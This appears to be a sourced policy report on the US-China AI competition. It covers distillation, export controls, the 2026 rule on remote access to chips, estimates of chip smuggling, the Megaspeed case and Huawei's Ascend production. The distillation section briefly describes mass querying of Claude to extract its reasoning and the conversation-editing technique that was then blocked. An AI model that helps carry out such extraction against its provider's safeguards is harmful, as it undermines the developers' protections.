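Published papers, such as DeepSeek's on memory, are the easiest way to learn a rival's methods. Releasing an open-weight model gives away even more, because other developers can download it, study its design and train it further without paying for pre-training. Pilz and colleagues warn that such a release is irreversible. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so American companies can learn from them too. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed, which may make open-weight models a less important way to learn from rivals.

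A competitor can also learn a lot from a product whose design remains secret. OpenAI's o1 showed that long chains of reasoning worked, and DeepSeek seemed to catch up with it within months. A company that knows an approach works doesn't have to use compute testing the alternatives. Engineers who change employers bring more detailed knowledge, including knowledge of failed experiments, which papers seldom report.

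Theft is another route. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* alleges that Chinese developers have stolen American AI technology directly, with help from China's security services. The institute is an advocacy group that wants a tougher policy towards China. Stolen weights would give a rival a finished model immediately, but training code and research notes could be worth more over time because the rival would need them to build the next model.

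### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn how to solve a problem instead of finding a solution by trial and error. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute.

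Developers often distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale "distillation attacks" and says that these attacks and loopholes in the chip controls have helped the laboratories stay close to their American rivals. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that distillers had sent large volumes of requests to its Claude models to extract their reasoning. MiniMax is among the companies Anthropic has accused, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

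China's government rejects the charges. WYSU (2026) reported in April that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, accused the United States of "unjustified suppression" of Chinese firms and said that China takes intellectual property seriously. In its technical papers, DeepSeek attributes its progress to its own specialist models and generated training tasks. These descriptions cannot settle whether it used another company's outputs, because a developer could include such outputs in its generated data.

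Distillation can supply only part of what a frontier model needs. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each would come to 50 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.1-Flash. The developer still has to pay for pre-training, and copied answers are most useful afterwards. Distillation also brings a model towards the level of the model it copies, so it is better for catching up than for taking the lead. Chinese developers cannot distil models that American laboratories keep to themselves. CNAS argues that distillation is still dangerous because each generation of copied models gives China lasting gains, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

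### Measures against distillation in 2026

The US government began to act in April. On the 22nd, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The next day the White House released a memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on distillation by foreign entities. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House specify which legal powers it would use, and that the Commerce Department consider whether distillers also benefit from renting American chips abroad.

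In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He also raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying them without a licence. In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the US Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which targets foreign adversaries that extract "key technical features" of closed American models. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

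The companies acted sooner than the government. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that could help them extract a model's reasoning. A company cannot block distillation completely while it sells access to its models, because a distiller's questions can look much like a customer's. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

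These defences seem to have had an effect by late November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. It attributes the delays to stronger defences at OpenAI and Anthropic and to a new American rule restricting access to data centres abroad. Because the stronger defences and the new rule came so close together, the delays do not show how much Chinese developers depended on distillation and how much on rented chips.

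According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that losing all access to computing power abroad would, by itself, lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to 12 or more. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, an extra six months between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

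## How do US export controls work, and how has China obtained chips despite them?

Moonshot could rent American chips abroad because, until November 2026, US export controls covered where a company sent a chip but not who used it over the internet. Washington has rewritten the controls several times since October 2022, but most versions left a gap that Chinese companies or their suppliers used until the next version appeared.

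### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. Most of them require the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning the sale outright. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the product, destination, buyer or purpose.

For AI chips, the product test relies on total processing performance (TPP):

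TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes the length of the numbers because chips handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives the same TPP.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

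The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had slower connections. Nvidia could sell it to China legally, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. A year after the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by covering chips whatever their connection speed. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, or at a lower rating if it packed a lot of processing into a small area of silicon.

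The 2023 rule still ignored memory, which often limits how fast a model can answer users. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but plenty of fast memory. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, it was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. They amount to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents by rated speed, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips. For the inference tasks IFP had in mind, those chips could have matched about 1.8 million H100s.

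In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20 as well. Smuggling boomed, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports.

Companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could buy large numbers of advanced chips without a licence, and some of those chips went on to China. To close this gap, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes the rule's three tiers: the United States and 18 close allies, with easy access to chips; Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, with almost none; and all other countries, with caps on how many chips they could buy. The rule also covered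 the weights of some advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and allied governments. The promised replacement took a year and a half to arrive, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. In June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that others had bought.

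In January 2026 the administration also loosened the controls on direct sales, when BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers and block unauthorised remote access. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, with combined computing power equal to three-quarters of what Chinese firms officially owned at the end of 2025.

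BIS has little ability to enforce those conditions inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can move chips after import, that shell companies can hide the real user, and that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes it hard to tell civilian use from military use. So far, though, Beijing may have limited the trade more than Washington has, since 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

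### The rule of November 2026

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

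The main purpose of the new interim final rule is to limit remote access to computing power, which BIS does by regulating the chips that go into data centres. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export. The new rule narrows that position without fully overturning it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

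According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or re-export an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant compute" to Chinese companies. The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the requirement still applies when a Chinese company rents through a Singaporean subsidiary. The same rules cover companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

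Significant compute means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This limit is low by the standards of frontier AI, at less than 0.05 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At the utilisation Meta achieved for Llama 3, 760 H100s would need about four months to pre-train DeepSeek's V3 and a year to pre-train V4. With newer hardware, the limit is about 300 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or slightly more than four full racks. A Chinese developer could still use that much computing power to run small experiments or serve a modest number of users.

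Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive may need a licence for the change of use. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product, because the usual exemption for goods with little American content does not apply.

The rule still depends on what the supplier knows about the eventual users, so a Chinese developer that rents through a shell company with no visible Chinese parent could get past an honest supplier. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build them there and use them from abroad.

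The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the eventual users are. BIS cites the risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, so the requirement falls mainly on non-American cloud companies.

The foundry provisions deal with chips that a Chinese company designs itself and has made abroad. Under a rule from January 2025, a chip factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has evidence to the contrary. This stops a designer from getting an AI processor made by describing it as something else. The 2026 rule gives factories, and the companies that package and test chips, fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Their options depend on where the designer and its parent company are based. Designers that the US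 government has approved or authorised face fewer obstacles.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which mainly threatens their supply of new chips. This could deter operators that replace their hardware every few years, but is less likely to deter those content to keep using the chips they have. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the details.

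The rule affected business before any deadline passed. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

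### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 combines two calculations. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so researchers can look for evidence among suppliers or among users.

To estimate smuggling from the supply side, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have been diverted or gone missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Its median guess was that 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.1 million. Epoch AI then lowered its median estimate to 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China.

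To make an estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. The volume per seller is much less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, it arrived at a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It then combined the two calculations, giving more weight to the first, to get the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

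Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest at least half of the total did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, whereas Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 make up nearly 40 per cent of the alleged total, but they did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's range includes the possibility that none did.

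Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's:

| Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and volumes largely from CNAS. An error in the CNAS estimate would therefore affect all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest, fastest chips.

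Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz compared customs data and found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the unexplained servers all held AI chips, this one route could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

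Nanos and colleagues argue from similar records that the trade grew in 2026. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026, which at the same price would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents.

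SemiAnalysis's larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, rests partly on a comparison between the chips leaving factories and the far smaller number it can find in data centres outside China. This method would also count chips in warehouses or unreported data centres as having gone to China. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the shortfall has another explanation. The customs records make the general claim credible, but the exact figure deserves less confidence than Epoch AI's published range.

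### Renting instead of importing

These estimates exclude rented chips. Before the 2026 rule, a Chinese developer could generally use a data centre in Malaysia as legally as an American developer could, provided nobody involved was under sanctions. The scale of this renting is uncertain, but King's illustration implies about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

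According to its own forecast, Moonshot is among the Chinese developers that depend on computing power abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on models.

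A developer that rents computing power avoids smugglers' prices and gets a working, maintained cluster. But its supplier can cut it off at any moment, so the new rule threatens rented capacity much more directly than smuggled chips, which keep working whatever the US government decides. To replace 0.7 million H100-equivalents without a licence, Chinese companies would need to rent the maximum amount from each of more than 900 data centres, none of them linked to another.

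Once rentals become harder, some renters may turn to smugglers. Epoch AI notes that smuggling rose when the H20 restriction gave buyers a stronger reason to use it. The licence requirement for the five additional countries should make that more difficult, because it reduces the supply of chips in the places where smugglers have been getting them.

### The Megaspeed case

The Megaspeed case shows why officials struggle to police the difference between the two routes. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, could buy Nvidia chips for its data centres in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers, but it would have needed a licence to send the same chips to China. The company denies the allegations against it, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December 2026.

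The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) says that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its premises with the Singaporean police.

Accounts of what happened next differ. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation stalled. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". According to the joint statement, which mentions no pause, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation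 after the inspection.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. BIS usually refuses licences to supply listed companies, which also have trouble getting spare parts and updates for equipment they already own (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen". Commerce can therefore delay a listing that other departments support.

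Nvidia says that it never received a formal warning. BIS can send a supplier an "is informed" letter saying that sales to a particular customer need a licence. In *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says that Megaspeed was neither the subject of such a letter nor on the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it. If so, the only announced bar on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed during those 17 months was one Nvidia imposed voluntarily. Scott has asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records and provide a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

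The case also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign in mid-November over an undisclosed connection with a former Megaspeed executive. The board's chair said that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but days later the directors voted unanimously to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had intervened on Huang's behalf. Nvidia announced the reinstatement on 23 November, the day of the Entity List decision, saying that senior government officials had given the board input and that it was confident the reinstatement posed no security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

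Huang's account of the smuggling changed within days. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written for the Senate hearing two days later, says only that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the new wording. The Senate statement also omits an earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, although Huang maintained at the hearing that it had.

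Huang told Scott that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, a claim that serves Nvidia's interests. His admission matters because the largest supplier no longer disputes that the trade exists. It does not establish how large the trade is or whether Megaspeed took part.

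### What the controls have achieved

Prices are good evidence that the controls have made chips scarcer in China. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Few companies would pay such a premium if they could order from Nvidia, and those that pay it get fewer chips for their money. Demand also exceeded legal supply. According to IFP, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, with more combined computing power than all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including the smuggled ones.

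The controls explain only part of the shortage, because Beijing has itself held back H20 and H200 chips. China's share of the world's computing power is also small partly because American companies have spent so much. Chinese firms might have bought less than their rivals even in an open market.

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, or what its developers would have done with them. The capability lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, but this does not establish that the controls did little. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and developers could rent better chips throughout, so strict controls have hardly existed for long enough to affect a generation of models. Without any controls, the lag might also have disappeared. A full assessment would also have to count side effects, including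 the encouragement the controls gave to China's own chip industry.

For the 2026 rule, the size of the rental market gives a rough forecast. If Chinese developers lost all their rented capacity and American ones took it over, the US lead in computing power would rise from about 5.8 to 1 to 8.4 to 1. The time needed to make up the difference is:

extra months = 12 × ln(8.4 ÷ 5.8) ÷ ln g

Here g is the yearly growth in effective compute. If better methods and more hardware together multiply effective compute by 15 a year, the rule adds less than two months to the lag. If only methods improve, and multiply it by three a year, the rule adds about four months. The present lag of four to eight months would then grow to roughly six to 12 months across the two cases. Ahmed discusses a forecast of up to nine months, which is within that range. Slower releases would add three months to Moonshot's average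 lag, which is also between the two calculated additions.

The effect would vary greatly between companies. A developer that trains on its own chips in China would lose little, while one that rents most of its computing power abroad could miss a generation of models. Smuggling, rentals inside the United States or generous licensing could reduce the effect. Since existing services can continue until February 2027 and large training runs take weeks or months, most of the effect would appear in models released later that year.

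## Can China make its own AI chips, and does selling it American ones slow that down?

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to buy domestic ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of its Ascend processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. But these chips are much slower than Nvidia's, and many contain foreign parts that China can no longer buy legally. American policymakers disagree about whether selling Nvidia chips to China would slow China's chip industry or simply give the country more computing power.

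### What limits Chinese production

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy ASML's EUV machines. SMIC instead exposes each wafer several times on older equipment. Its best process in mass production packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips packs 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then. With fewer transistors, a chip of a given size has fewer units for doing calculations, which limits its speed. The repeated exposures also limit how many chips SMIC can make, because they take up machine time and add opportunities for mistakes.

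A designer can compensate for low density by making the die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, larger. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The yield Y, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. SMIC does not publish its yields, so Epoch AI illustrates the problem by supposing that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work. That implies about one defect for every 380 square millimetres, and the formula then gives the yields of larger dies:

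| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest possible size | 800 | 12% |

The Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950 each combine two dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies for the 910C, after Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through a shell company. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC and has switched to smaller dies. At the defect rate in this example, the change doubles the usable silicon from each wafer but leaves less room for computing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also use two dies, but these are close to the maximum size and have about twice the area of the 950's.

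Huawei also sells imperfect chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in many versions, with different numbers of processing cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Huawei therefore gets more chips from each wafer than the table suggests, but some are slower.

In 2026 the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 910C needs eight stacks of it. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in January 2025, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. In 2025 SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, according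 to The Decoder.

Huawei has adapted to its shortage of HBM by making two versions of the 950 chip. It designed the 950PR for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. This version probably uses a more plentiful kind of memory and moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second. Writing the answer depends more on fast memory, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second.

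### Why Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise the September study behind the estimate that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The study works out how many chips each source of memory can support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
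| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output of 5.9 million chips equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is only 6 per cent. The Hudson Institute cites a lower IFP estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

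For 2028, Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would close most of the memory gap in two years. But Nvidia's chips would get faster so quickly that Huawei's output would rise only from about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent, or around a million H100-equivalents a year. By then, slow chips would limit Huawei's output almost as much as scarce memory.

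The 1 per cent figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of them a year, each about half as fast as an H100, they would add 0.4 percentage points. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's share would rise to 11 per cent in 2028 if it received ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM, but considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Other Chinese designers add to the national total, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the country's AI computing power.

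Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is four times as high. Foreign dies and memory probably explain much of the difference, and Huawei cannot count on getting them again. Even if Huawei's output in 2028 is four times Epoch AI's forecast, it would still make only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

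The outlook to 2030 is less certain because Chinese memory production is growing fast. In an optimistic case, Chinese manufacturers would start processing two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 per cent of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. Even if Nvidia's production had not grown since 2028, it would still be making about seven times as much.

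### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told a conference in September 2025, "We will follow a 1-year release cycle and double compute with each release," according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. At that pace, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be four times as fast as the 950. In September 2026 Huawei presented a more ambitious plan, which Somala and Bye say would bring a sevenfold gain over two generations.

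SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so Huawei must improve its chips mostly by other means. It plans to put more silicon into each chip and to design it for shorter, less precise numbers. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a similar strategy for the whole industry, in which factories double their wafer output and designers combine small dies in advanced packages. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

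Huawei also plans to connect far more chips into one system. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's planned SuperPoD links 8,192, but distant chips share connections. The system should work well when software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and less well when data must cross the whole system. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much speed the system loses.

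Huawei's plans for after 2030 depend on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fitted 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. A large AI chip is much harder to stack because it produces far more heat and both of its large layers have to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimetre dies would.

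The United States may find it hard to stop China from stacking chips under its present controls. Epoch AI found that they do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of such machines, made about 27 per cent of its sales to China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter. But Huawei does not plan to stack Ascend chips until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly expects to start stacking denser dies in 2028.

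### What Ascend chips can already do

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips. One difficulty was that Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

Running a finished model has gone better. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s, and reported that the system was already handling substantial user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second.

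The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, which would make such a short wait remarkable if the chips had processed all of them afresh. But 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2 per cent of the input came from a cache of text that DeepSeek had already processed. At full load, each card handled 26,030 new tokens of input a second. Including cached tokens raises the figure to:

26,030 / (1 − 0.972) ≈ 929,600

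The larger number fairly measures the service users received, but the chips did only one thirty-sixth of the work it implies. The results still show that Huawei's chips can serve a good model quickly to paying customers. They are not evidence that DeepSeek could train its next model on these chips, or that Huawei can make enough of them.

Huawei is also stronger in inference when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data to and from memory. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei ships in 2028 to have 3.2 per cent as much total memory bandwidth as Nvidia's, about three times the equivalent figure for computing power. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

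Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Shan and Patel argue that Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove and improve its chips, while DeepSeek needs computing power it cannot buy elsewhere. Both views may be partly right, because tuning software for one finished model is easier than making new training methods run reliably on thousands of chips.

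### Beijing's policy

China's government was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and gave the fund's third phase 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Geopolitechs cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip factories that would together have more capacity than SMIC's comparable production lines.

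China's total chipmaking capacity is a poor guide to its supply of AI chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's capacity grew by about 10 per cent in a year, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip. An industry expert told the newspaper that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

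Beijing also tries to guarantee customers for Chinese manufacturers. In September 2025 the internet regulator ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited by InnovationAus. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports a projection by the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026, while Huawei would have about half.

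In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of a better American chip, the H200, to approved buyers in China, and negotiated a 25 per cent share of the revenue, according to Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. Beijing held back until July, when it told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. Each had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, notes that this was less than half of what the companies had requested.

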